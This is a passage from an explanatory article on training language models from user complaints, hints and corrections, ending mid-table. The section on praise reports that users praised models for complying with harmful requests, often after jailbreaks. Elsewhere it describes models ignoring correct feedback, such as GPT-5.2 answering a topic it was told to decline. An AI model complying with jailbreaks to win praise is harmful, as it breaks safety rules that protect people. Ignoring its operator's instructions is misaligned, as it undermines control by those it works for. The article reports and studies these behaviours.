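# Training language models on hints, corrections and complaints instead of correct answers

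## What non-answer feedback is and why it is hard to learn from

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then adjust it in post-training to make its responses more useful. In post-training they mostly use material that experts prepare outside ordinary conversation, which *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) lists as checkable questions, fixed demonstrations and rankings. People who simply use a model seldom produce such material. They write "that's wrong", ask for something shorter, or point out a mistake without correcting it. Reactions like these, which do not contain the correct response, are non-answer feedback.

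Suppose someone asks a model what a customer pays for an £80 coat after the shop takes off 25% and then adds 20% tax. The model responds in four steps:

1. 25% of £80 is £20.
2. £80 − £20 = £60.
3. 20% of £60 is £15.
4. £60 + £15 = £75, so the customer pays £75.

The user writes back, "step 3 has an error". The user is right, since 20% of £60 is £12 and the coat costs £72, but the message doesn't mention £12 or £72.

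### Labels, preference pairs and the user's message

Researchers call the model under training the policy. For any context $x$, it defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over possible responses $y$. Because the model writes one token at a time, the log-probability of a response, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a text that someone has supplied as the right response. A reward is a number that scores a response, and reinforcement learning makes the policy's own high-reward responses more probable.

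A ground-truth label for the coat problem would be the number 72, or a worked solution that ends with 72. Developers can fine-tune the model directly on the worked solution. They can also use the number alone to train the model by reward, letting it try the problem and giving 1 to each response that ends in 72 and 0 to the rest.

A preference pair needs two responses to the same question and a judgement about which is better. Here the £75 response would be the loser, and the winner would be another attempt that reaches £72. Training then raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, either through a reward model (a second model trained to score responses) or through direct preference optimisation, which applies a loss directly to the pairs. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fine-tuning teaches particular tokens, while preference training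 compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

"Step 3 has an error" fits neither format because it doesn't give the correct answer, 72, and nobody has written a second response. A developer could convert it into a reward of −1, but that would lose "step 3", the most useful part. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) say that such text carries more information than the single bit in a pass-or-fail reward and costs less to obtain than a full demonstration.

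### How much each kind of feedback reveals

A bare verdict, such as "that's wrong", is the least informative kind of feedback. The learner can infer that its response failed as a whole, but not whether the cause was a slip in one multiplication or a hopeless method. It has also ruled out only one of an enormous number of possible responses. Praise is more informative, because a response that the user has checked and approved can serve as a training target.

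Users also repeat their request, often in new words, as in "No, what does the coat cost *after* tax?" This is a less certain sign of a mistake than "wrong", since the original question may have been unclear. But the rewording can show what the user meant and the model missed. It doesn't show whether any step in the model's answer was false.

A pointer such as "step 3 has an error" narrows the search to one line. If the user read from the top and stopped at the first mistake, steps 1 and 2 stand. The learner still lacks the right value, and it cannot tell whether step 4 has a fault of its own. (It has none: £60 + £15 really is £75.)

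When feedback gives a specific fix, such as "multiply 60 by 0.2 in step 3", the learner can redo the step and carry the result forward. The scope of an instruction can still be unclear. For example, "Shorter, please" does not specify how short the answer should be, or whether the next user wants the same.

Edited text gives the exact replacement tokens. A user who changes £15 to £12 in step 3 has supplied part of the answer, and a complete and correct edit would be a label. But many users stop editing early. If this user does, step 4 still ends in £75, and the edit doesn't show whether the user approved that line or never read it.

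*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this ordering. A learner must find one hidden solution of $L$ steps, choosing each step from $S$ candidates. It submits whole solutions and sees only the feedback, never the reward. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the longest run of attempts in which the reward of each attempt is still uncertain given the feedback on the earlier ones. With only right-or-wrong verdicts, difficulty grows as $S^L$, because the learner must enumerate entire solutions. If the teacher names the first wrong step, the learner can work out one step at a time, and difficulty grows as $S \times L$. If the teacher also corrects that step, difficulty grows as $L$, and with a full demonstration it is constant.

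In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured something similar in practice. They took a set of good responses, planted one small error in each, and asked a model to improve them, varying what a simulated user told it. An LLM judge (a language model that scores responses) then checked whether each error was gone.

| What the feedback contains | Growth of difficulty, Xu and colleagues | With 4 steps and 10 candidates for each | Errors repaired by Gemini 3 Flash, Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Errors repaired by Qwen3-8B, same test |
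|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A problem exists | $S^L$ | 10,000 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What or where the problem is | $S \times L$ | 40 | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | $L$ | 4 | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| The full solution | constant | 1 | – | – |

The theory and the experiment rank the types of feedback in the same order but differ greatly on the size of the gaps, as expected. The theoretical learner starts with no idea which steps are plausible, while a trained model already finds most planted errors unaided, and a verdict adds less the stronger the model is. The theory also assumes that feedback is right on average and that a teacher comments on one attempt after another. In the experiment, the same model that planted the error also wrote the simulated feedback, and nobody updated any weights. The percentages therefore measure how much a message can help a model while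 the model is reading it, not how much of that help would remain after training.

### Five obstacles to training on it

That separation matters because the feedback is available only during the conversation. A model that sees "step 3 has an error" will often repair step 3, but its parameters don't change, so the next customer with a coat gets £75 again. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole exchange does not solve this. Song and colleagues found that it improved the second attempt, which the model made after seeing the feedback, but did little for the first.

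Non-answer feedback gives the model no target to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a chosen text, and the only new text here is the user's complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* that conversations come without labels, expert demonstrations, comparisons or rewards. One option is to have a model rewrite the response to take the feedback into account, then train on the rewrite. But Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that a rewriting model tends to change more than the user complained about. The model being trained would then learn the rewriter's layout and tone along with the corrected fact.

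The user also sees only one response, while a preference pair and many reinforcement learning methods need at least two. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, that samples several responses to a question and credits each with its own reward minus the group's average. With a single response, the average equals that response's reward, so the credit is zero. A developer can sample more responses to the coat question later, but the user won't be there to grade them.

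It can also be hard to tell which parts of a response to penalise. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a penalty for the £75 answer also makes the correct discount in steps 1 and 2 less likely. Even the pointer to step 3 leaves it unclear how to treat step 4, which adds correctly but contains the wrong final figure. A message can also contain several kinds of feedback. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user corrects a fact, insists on a length limit, asks for a kitchen analogy and requests an unrelated poem. They treat the fact and the limit as requirements that any valid response must meet, and the analogy as an optional refinement. The poem request gives no guidance on the original task. A single score for the whole message would merge the requirements, the refinement and the unrelated request.

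Feedback can also be absent, mistaken or a matter of taste. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discards cases where users of an online retailer's agent change the subject or walk away, since these reveal little about the recommendation. A user who leaves after reading "£75" may be satisfied or may have given up. If the user had instead written "step 2 has an error", training that took the comment at face value would move the model away from a correct subtraction. Praise can mislead too. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that users praised a model for complying with harmful requests it should have refused.

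Feedback based on personal taste is harder to filter out, because the user is not wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That feedback is useful for answering this person, but it would be a poor rule for everyone who wants pasta. When they used a model to classify real feedback, it labeled only 47.9% as applying to all users who ask the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of the model's decisions, so the share is approximate, but only a very large error would make taste a marginal problem.

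Finally, the data shifts as the model changes. Training is on-policy when it uses responses that the current policy produced, but conversation logs usually come from an earlier version or another model altogether. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on logs of responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and they lacked the token probabilities needed for an exact statistical correction for this mismatch. Logged complaints may concern mistakes that the current policy no longer makes and miss the ones it has picked up since. Fresh data is also a problem because each update changes the responses, which in turn change what users say, so the policy influences its own training data.

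### Early work, 2016 to 2023

*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) tested whether a model could learn from a teacher's replies, using ten tasks that differed in what the teacher said after an answer. Each task had one set of questions about short stories ("Where is Mary?") and another about films. In some tasks the teacher only said "no" to a wrong answer. In others the teacher added the correct answer, a supporting fact, or a hint that named the answer's category, such as "they are downstairs" for the kitchen. In most tasks, correct answers also came with a separate reward, but one task gave it only half the time and another never gave it. The answers in the training data came from a fixed policy that was right 50%, 10% or 1% of the time.

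Weston compared four ways to train the same small network. Plain imitation trained it to copy every answer in the data, including the wrong ones. Reward-based imitation trained it to copy only the rewarded answers. Forward prediction used no rewards and trained it to predict the teacher's next reply. The fourth method combined forward prediction with reward-based imitation.

In forward prediction, the network reads the story and the question and spreads probability over the candidate answers. An extra layer marks the candidate the learner gave, and the network predicts the reply from that mixture. If most of the probability is on "kitchen" and the learner answered "bedroom", the mark has little effect on the mixture, and "no" becomes the likely reply. The method works because the network has to give the right answer a high probability to predict "yes" and "no" well. After training, Weston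 removed the extra layer and used the rest of the network to answer questions.

These are the accuracies on the story questions, in per cent, for training answers that were right 50%, 10% and 1% of the time:

| What the teacher gave | Reward-based imitation | Forward prediction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 99 / 92 / 91 | 93 / 54 / 30 | 99 / 92 / 96 |
| Verdict and hint | 99 / 91 / 90 | 97 / 99 / 66 | 99 / 100 / 100 |
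| Verdict and correct answer | 99 / 96 / 92 | 99 / 96 / 99 | 99 / 100 / 98 |
| Same, with no reward at all | 20 / 22 / 29 | 100 / 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 / 99 |

Plain imitation, for comparison, fell from 79% to 21% on the verdict task as the training answers got worse. The last row of the table shows the result Weston called surprising, that a model learned to answer questions without any reward. In that task, however, the teacher stated the correct answer whenever the learner missed it. Forward prediction never used rewards, so its scores in the top two rows are the real test of non-answer feedback, and they are good only when the training answers are right often enough. If 99 replies in 100 are "no", a network can predict the reply without using any information about Mary. On the harder film questions, the combined method averaged 69%, 60% and 50% over the ten tasks, ahead of either method alone.

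The set-up also made learning easier, because the teacher's replies came from templates, the answers came from a list short enough to score one by one, and the policy never changed. Later the same year, in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) let the model train on replies to its own answers. They noted that a zero reward might mean either a wrong answer or a missing reward. They also found that the model could end up always giving the same output when one kind of reply dominated, and countered this by balancing the replies and occasionally trying random answers. In part of the work, paid human teachers replaced the templates, and some gave real hints, such as a reminder that the question had asked for a genre and not a name.

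Research then went in several directions. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), the learner treated a teacher's remarks as evidence about a hidden reward and estimated how much the teacher valued each feature of the task. The study's human teachers mixed praise and blame with instructions and plain facts, according to *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024). The chatbot project in *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) asked for a verdict on each response, free text on what had gone wrong and, in some cases, an improved response. By 2023 large language models could read feedback without special training, and *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) introduced eight groups of tasks in which an agent must learn from words alone. It separates feedback into judgements of current performance, explanations of past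 behaviour and suggestions for the future. Song and colleagues have revived forward prediction by training a language model to predict the critique of its own response, in addition to reinforcement learning.

### The order of work

Weston wrote the teacher's lines, so every reply was feedback and every verdict was true. Developers who train on real conversations have to check whether both are true of their data. They first find the follow-up messages that react to a response and work out what they mean. They then test whether the feedback improves the model's answers, since no loss function can recover information that a message doesn't contain. Converting the feedback into a training signal is worthwhile only if it does. That signal may be a reward for one response, a pair of winning and losing samples, or a target for each token. Developers can then keep collecting feedback from live users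 and training on it, but they have to guard against errors from the first update onward, because a model that learns from a mistaken complaint will repeat the mistake to other users.

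## Finding feedback in conversations and deciding what it says

A conversation log doesn't mark which messages are feedback. After the £75 answer, a user might write "step 3 has an error", ask about a different coat, or say thanks and leave. Developers therefore start by labelling every follow-up message, first as feedback or something else and then by kind. Rating buttons would spare them this work, but *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit ratings at only 1–3%.

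### Five classes of feedback

Liu's group and Don-Yehiya's group both use the five classes of feedback that Don-Yehiya's group proposed in 2024. A message that fits none of them, such as a new question, counts as ordinary conversation.

| Class | Example after the £75 answer |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I meant the price at the till, tax included" |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "20% of 60 is 12, not 15" |
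| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "Step 3 has an error" |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure about the tax?" |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" |

The classes are coarse. "That's wrong" and "step 3 has an error" get the same label, although the second is far more useful to a learner. The request to make the pasta recipe vegan is classed as "error, with a correction", even though the recipe contained no error.

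The two groups also define clarification differently. Liu and colleagues use the term when the user wants information that the response left out. In their newer prompt, Don-Yehiya and colleagues use it when the user doubts the response or asks the model to verify it. Leaving out information is a fault, but a user's doubt doesn't always indicate one, because people also write "are you sure?" after correct answers.

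Some messages fit two classes. Liu and colleagues found only five such messages among more than 400, and gave each the more informative label. They ranked pointing out an error with a correction first, followed by pointing out an error without one, asking for clarification, and rephrasing. This rule assumes that no message contains both praise and a complaint, but one of their examples begins "Good answer" and then asks for the missing steps. A labelling model can avoid the problem by returning several labels per message.

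### How common feedback is

Most counts of feedback come from WildChat, a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations with members of the public, who got free access in return for their logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to sort the user messages. It classed 27.07% as opening requests, 40.40% as new requests, 26.51% as re-attempts at the same task with some feedback, 4.77% as re-attempts without feedback, and 1.25% as praise. Opening requests can't be feedback, so the paper's figures are more informative as shares of follow-ups, where re-attempts with feedback make up 36% and praise 1.7%.

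After the fifth turn, re-attempts with feedback made up 83.15% of user messages. Conversations often run long because the user hasn't got what they wanted, while satisfied users tend to leave without comment.

This method counts feedback generously. The prompt gave GPT-4o two user messages to compare, without the response in between. In one published example of a re-attempt with feedback, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then how different social classes there see it. The second question could just as well come from someone who liked the first answer.

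Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, looked more narrowly for signs that a user was satisfied or dissatisfied. Among 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations, they found dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). The better-known figures for their dataset, 12% and 5%, come from Wang and colleagues, who counted 88,920 unique conversations. In both counts, dissatisfied conversations outnumber satisfied ones by more than two to one.

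| Who labelled WildChat | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for Shi and colleagues | Dissatisfaction | 4.4% of all utterances |
| GPT-4o, for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Re-attempts with feedback | 36% of follow-ups |
| People, for Liu and colleagues | Any of the five classes | 92% of follow-ups (165 of 179) |

The last row rests on only 34 conversations, and nearly half of its messages come from the fifth turn or later, but sampling alone can't explain a range from 4% to 92%. The three groups counted different things, so a rate of feedback means little without its definition. *WildReward* (2026) reports that even among the WildChat follow-ups a model had labelled neutral, about 14% were related questions that might carry implicit feedback.

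### Labelling by rubric

Shi and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier method called SPUR, which repeatedly prompts GPT-4 to describe what satisfied and dissatisfied users typically do, based on conversations that users have marked with a thumbs up or down. With small changes, this produced nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, praise and following the model's advice, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision, pointing out a factual error and objecting to the style.

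GPT-4o then read each conversation and listed every sign that applied to each user message. It also recorded whether the message was feedback on the previous response, a refinement of an unclear request, a continuation or a new topic.

To check GPT-4o's dissatisfaction labels, four annotators labeled 50 conversations containing more than 500 utterances. At least two people labeled each conversation, and they settled disagreements by discussion. By their labels, 83.3% of the messages GPT-4o flagged were truly dissatisfied (precision), and it flagged 48.4% of the truly dissatisfied messages (recall). If those rates hold for the whole collection, where GPT-4o flagged 27,711 utterances, about 48,000 are truly dissatisfied, or 7.6% instead of 4.4%.

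Requests for revision made up 50.4% of the dissatisfaction signs, and factual errors made up 18.6%. The satisfaction label includes users who merely joke with the model or share personal details, and 18.4% of the satisfaction signs were "getting there", meaning the response had improved but the user still wasn't fully satisfied. A developer who wants only finished, approved responses would have to remove those.

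### How well models detect feedback

Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in 109 conversations, the 34 from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people compare anonymous models. Two of them independently labelled about 54 of the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.70 for whether a message was feedback, 0.74 for whether it was complaint, praise or neither, and 0.60 for its exact class. Shi and colleagues' annotators reached 0.70 on satisfaction but only 0.54 on dissatisfaction. Since people disagree this much, a model can't be expected to reproduce one person's labels.

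GPT-4o-mini did much worse, with a precision of 61.1% and a recall of 35.9% when given whole conversations and a prompt that contained examples. If 500 out of 1,000 follow-up messages contained feedback, the model would find about 180 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 114 other messages, since only 61.1% of what it flags is feedback. If a developer treated every flagged message as a complaint and penalised the response before it, nearly two in five penalties would go to responses that nobody criticised.

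| Detector | Target | Precision | Recall | Found among 500 real cases | False cases alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Liu and colleagues | Any feedback | 61.1% | 35.9% | 180 | 114 |
| GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues | Dissatisfaction | 83.3% | 48.4% | 242 | 48 |
| GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues | Satisfaction | 73.2% | 73.6% | 368 | 135 |

The first row may even be too favorable, because it assumes the same precision as in the test. Precision falls when a smaller share of the data is feedback, and about two thirds of the test messages were feedback. GPT-4o-mini flagged 36% of those and 47% of the other messages. At those rates, 500 messages that aren't feedback would add about 233 false cases, more than the 180 true ones.

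When GPT-4o-mini sorted messages into complaint, praise or neither, it found 58.2% of the complaints (recall), but only 29.9% of the messages it labelled complaints were complaints (precision). For praise, recall was 32.0% and precision 25.8%. These results don't fit the earlier recall of 35.9%, because praise is too rare to lower the overall figure that much, so the counting must have differed between the two tests. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but GPT-4o-mini is a poor detector by any of these figures.

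In all of these tests, outsiders decided what the user had meant. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, instead used 107 English ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. A detector had to pick out the messages that came right after such a response. Its score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision going down its ranking of messages from most to least likely to follow such a response. Guessing scores 17.8%, because that is the share of messages that did follow one.

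Given only the user's message, GPT-5.1 scored 25.9%. BERT-small, a tiny model fine-tuned on about 490 of the messages, scored 33.1%, and nothing the researchers tried scored above 33.2%. Adding the response that the user was reacting to lowered GPT-5.1's score to 19.9%, barely above guessing. In one error, a user followed an explanation of a search function with a line of code, and the model labeled this as displeasure, apparently because the subject had changed.

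Some of this failure is a poor measure of the detectors, because a dissatisfied user may write nothing that shows it. Such a message would be useless for training even if a detector flagged it. But other missed messages contain clear feedback. One user asked for an Instagram bio, got a wordy one and replied "SHORTER". Methods that look for unusual messages handled such cases better when they also received the user's previous message. The messages this helped them catch averaged 10.4 words, while those they caught without it averaged 27.6.

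A user can also change the request, in which case the earlier response may have been right. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) give the example of someone who plans a trip for a wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. They had 16 models sort follow-ups into normal dialogue, open revisions and unacknowledged conflicts like this one. The models identified 25% of the conflicts on average and 53% at best, and often labelled the rest as normal dialogue. A labeller that misses these conflicts will sometimes mark a response as wrong for not meeting a demand the user hadn't yet made.

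### Why praise is a doubtful signal

Praise may be unsafe to train on, even when it seems to approve a whole response. To see what users were praising, Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity rater to score three sets of 1,000 prompts from each collection: prompts that had led to praise, prompts that had led to complaints, and random prompts. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the random ones, probably because some users praised responses that complied with harmful requests, as described earlier.

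In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the prompts before praise were also the worst written. They averaged 0.18 on a quality scale, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. Many were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user praised the model to get it to go further. WildChat didn't show this drop (0.33 against 0.31), perhaps because fewer of its users were testing a model's limits.

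The toxicity differences are small, and the researchers selected the prompts with the same GPT-4o-mini detector whose praise labels were mostly wrong. The mechanism is still serious for training. A developer who rewards every praised response will reward some that break safety rules, and praise is so scarce that praise for a few hundred jailbreaks can be a noticeable share of the total. Complaints don't seem to have the opposite bias. Refusals made up less than 3% of the responses in every group and were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, so penalising criticised responses would not mainly penalise refusals.

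### Separating general feedback from personal taste

Complaints mix general faults with personal taste, such as the wish for vegan pasta. To separate the two, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the praise from the feedback they had extracted and asked Gemini 3 Flash whether each remaining item would improve the answer for another user with the same question. Their prompt classed factual errors, flawed logic, safety problems and missing crucial information as general, and taste ("make it shorter") and anything that depends on the user's own situation as personal. By these definitions, the model judged 47.9% of the items to be general.

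The human annotator checked 165 decisions and marked 86.1% as correct, 7.3% as incorrect and 6.7% as outside their knowledge. That is about 92% correct among the decisions they could judge. A blind check might give a lower figure, because the annotator saw the model's label and reasoning, which makes it easier to agree.

The filter processes one message at a time, so it can't distinguish rare tastes from common ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used a model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. It found that 36.0% preferred concise responses and 49.9% preferred fuller ones, so "shorter, please" would be a bad rule to apply to everyone. But 84.5% preferred a serious tone and only 4.9% a casual one. The filter would probably still discard a complaint about jokes as a matter of taste, even though nearly every user with a preference would agree with it.

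Developers can recover such cases by grouping the rejected feedback and keeping requests that recur across many users. They can also pair personal feedback with a profile of the user who gave it, as that project did in training, if the finished product will also have user profiles.

### Choosing what to keep and what to check

Messages in which the user points out an error and corrects it are the first to keep, because they show what to change. Messages that point out an error without correcting it are also worth keeping, preferably split by whether the user identifies the fault or only says "wrong". A rephrased request helps when the new wording adds something, but a bare repeat is at most weak evidence that the response was bad. Among clarifications, requests for missing information are useful, but "are you sure?" mostly isn't. Praise should stay out of training unless the request passes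 a safety check and the user clearly approves of the response rather than just ending the chat politely.

The evidence weakly favours fine-tuning a small classifier to do the labelling over prompting a large general model. Besides the result for BERT-small, Wang, Zhu and Ning found that a model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,487 synthetic examples, beat the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 at their task. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a developer should try one of those as well. A developer should also test which input to give the labeller, because including the response made GPT-5.1 worse, even though it should help a labeller understand the reaction to it.

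Precision usually matters more than recall when detecting feedback, since a busy service produces plenty of messages and mistaking one for a complaint trains the model away from a good response. Low recall does harm when the detector consistently misses the same kind of feedback. For example, a detector that overlooks curt messages will leave the model with little evidence that its answers are too long.

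Hand-checking only the flagged messages would never reveal such a pattern. A developer needs one random sample of flagged messages to estimate precision and another of unflagged messages to see what the detector misses. With 200 flagged messages and a precision near 60%, the estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Rare classes need their own samples, because the average can look acceptable even when three in four praise labels are wrong. A second person should label part of each sample without seeing the first person's labels or the model's. If the two people often disagree, the developer needs to improve the definitions before working on the detector.

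## Testing whether the feedback improves the model's answers

A developer can collect thousands of genuine complaints like "step 3 has an error" without knowing whether they help the model. Every training method that uses the content of feedback assumes that the model answers better after reading it. Some methods train the model to imitate its rewritten answer, or use that answer as the winning sample in a preference pair. Others use the model with the feedback in its context as a teacher for the same model without it. If the model reads "step 3 has an error" and still answers £75, or switches to another wrong figure, these methods have no better answer to train on. Methods that reduce each message to a verdict don't need the assumption, because the model never has to act on the words.

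The assumption takes little compute to test, since the developer only has to generate answers and compare them, without changing any weights. But the comparison is easy to get wrong, and Liu's group and Don-Yehiya's group drew opposite conclusions from similar experiments.

### What to compare the rewrite with

Comparing a rewrite only with the original response overstates the effect of the feedback. A model that answered £75 through a slip may well get the correct answer, £72, on its next try, whatever the user wrote. If a stronger model writes the rewrite, some of the improvement also comes from its greater ability. The test therefore also needs an answer that the rewriting model produces without the feedback.

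| Version | What the model reads | In the coat example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from scratch | The request | The question about the coat |
| Revision without feedback | The request and the original response | The question and the four steps, with an instruction to improve them |
| Rewrite with feedback | The request, the original response and the feedback | The same, plus "step 3 has an error" |

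Don-Yehiya's group compares the rewrite with a revision made without feedback. This isolates the effect of the feedback, because everything else the model reads is the same. Liu's group compares the rewrite with an answer written from scratch, so the result also depends on the effect of the original response. If the original is poor, the rewrite can repeat its layout or mistakes. The comparison is still useful in practice, because if answers from scratch are just as good, the developer can discard the old response and the feedback and keep only the question.

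In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how much the baseline matters. They gave five recent models 30 tasks that require specialist knowledge and graded the answers against a list of requirements. They measured the share of requirements missed in a model's first answer that its best later attempt met.

| What the model received before trying again | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
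| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a bare verdict | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and a critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

The verdict repaired about a third of the faults, no more than the fresh tries in the top row. The uninformed critique did no better, presumably because it contained little that the model couldn't have worked out alone. Feedback doubled the repair rate only when the critic knew what the answer should contain. Users often know what an answer to their own request should contain, but they don't have the grader's list, so 73.8% is close to a best case.

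The value of a verdict also depends on the model and the task. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its program had failed raised its success rate within five attempts by 17 to 26 points compared with independent attempts. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the same verdict changed the rate by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet could apparently work out for itself why its code had failed. Developers should therefore run the test with the same model and kind of questions they will use in training.

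### How much of a correct hint the model uses

Even when feedback is correct, a model may not act on it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested this under favourable conditions. A model answered a question and, if it was wrong, received feedback and tried again, up to ten times. Each time it could read all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The feedback came in three levels:

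1. A bare verdict told the model that its answer was wrong.
2. In self-generated feedback, the same model received the correct answer, and a worked solution if one existed, and explained which step had gone wrong.
3. In strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same information.

None of the levels revealed the answer. The feedback writer had instructions to withhold it, and a filter masked it wherever it still appeared. In the coat example, the feedback could explain how to calculate the tax in step 3, but the filter would hide "£72".

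The nine tasks covered competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU, MMLU Pro and the science test GPQA) and two kinds of five-digit multiplication, one of which used the rules of base 16. The models answering the questions were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

Better feedback made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 46.7% when it got only verdicts. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. But every model fell short of its target, the accuracy of a model that acts on all the feedback it receives. Even the best models were 15 to 25 points below target on AIME, or roughly five to seven of its 30 problems, and 3 to 8 points below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came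 within the first two to four attempts.

To find out why, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that the two Claude versions never solved. Depending on the task, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not following sound feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample.

Jiang and colleagues call this resistance, but the word covers both a model that ignores a hint and one that tries to follow it but can't. Telling a model that the tax step is wrong doesn't teach it to work out a percentage. Hiding the answer can also make the feedback vague. In one example, Llama 4 Scout named wheat as the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback was to reconsider which cereal came first, without naming another. The model chose wheat again and cited Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding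 wheat as its reason.

Jiang and colleagues found that feedback corrected fewer errors when the model was more confident. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question and checking how much the final answers varied. Where nearly all the samples agreed, feedback corrected almost none of the errors, and where they varied most, it corrected 40% to 80%. The model had already received the feedback when the samples were taken, so the measure partly reflects whether the feedback had changed its answer. Even so, confident mistakes seem to be the hardest to fix this way, and they are the ones a developer most wants to train away. Asking models whether they understood the feedback didn't help identify the problem, because they answered yes more than 95% of the time, including when they then failed to apply it.

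Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, found far less resistance with more explicit feedback. Each of their 1,000 problems, in subjects from mathematics to law, has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 18.7% of the problems on its first attempt. It passed 20.8% after four more rounds without feedback, and 98.4% after four rounds in which it was told which checklist items it had failed. Small models gained less, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 1.4% to 30.1%.

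Much of the difficulty was knowing what to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to improve its answers alone, its score rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, but with the complete checklist it reached 75.8%. In another test, models received feedback on only half of the checklist. They fixed the faults it mentioned and left most of the others alone, so a complaint about one mistake probably won't fix the rest of an answer.

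The two studies are compatible. A checklist item states what a good answer must contain. Lee and colleagues derived most of their checklists from reference answers, so an item can give away part of the answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues hid the answer. Some real messages fall between these extremes, but many contain less information than either kind of feedback.

The models in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* are now old, but Yen and colleagues found newer ones ignoring feedback too. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to grade 842 revisions, and it rated 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 22% as addressing none. In one case, GPT-5.2 had been instructed to advise on side jobs and decline other topics. It answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant, and the feedback was that it should have declined. Over five attempts it kept answering the question and changed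 only the side job it recommended. On tasks with many requirements, even revisions that addressed all of the feedback often failed, because the fix broke something that had been right.

For training, such failures mainly reduce the amount of usable data, because a developer can sample several rewrites and keep those that fix the fault without introducing new faults. Jiang and colleagues found that sampling 25 answers and excluding those the model had already tried improved accuracy, though not up to the target. But the developer needs a reliable way to tell good rewrites from bad, and the dispute between Liu's group and Don-Yehiya's group is largely about whether the usual scorers provide one.

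### Rewrites that score no better than fresh answers

Liu and colleagues took 1,000 responses that users had apparently criticised from each of two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini, which they chose as a stronger model than the ones that wrote the originals, rewrote each response using the feedback and also answered each request from scratch. A reward model then scored the versions twice, once with the user's complaint added to the request and once with the request alone. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named version won.

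| Comparison | LMSYS, scorer saw the complaint | LMSYS, scorer didn't | WildChat, scorer saw the complaint | WildChat, scorer didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite with feedback against answer from scratch | 48% | 19% | 44% | 9% |
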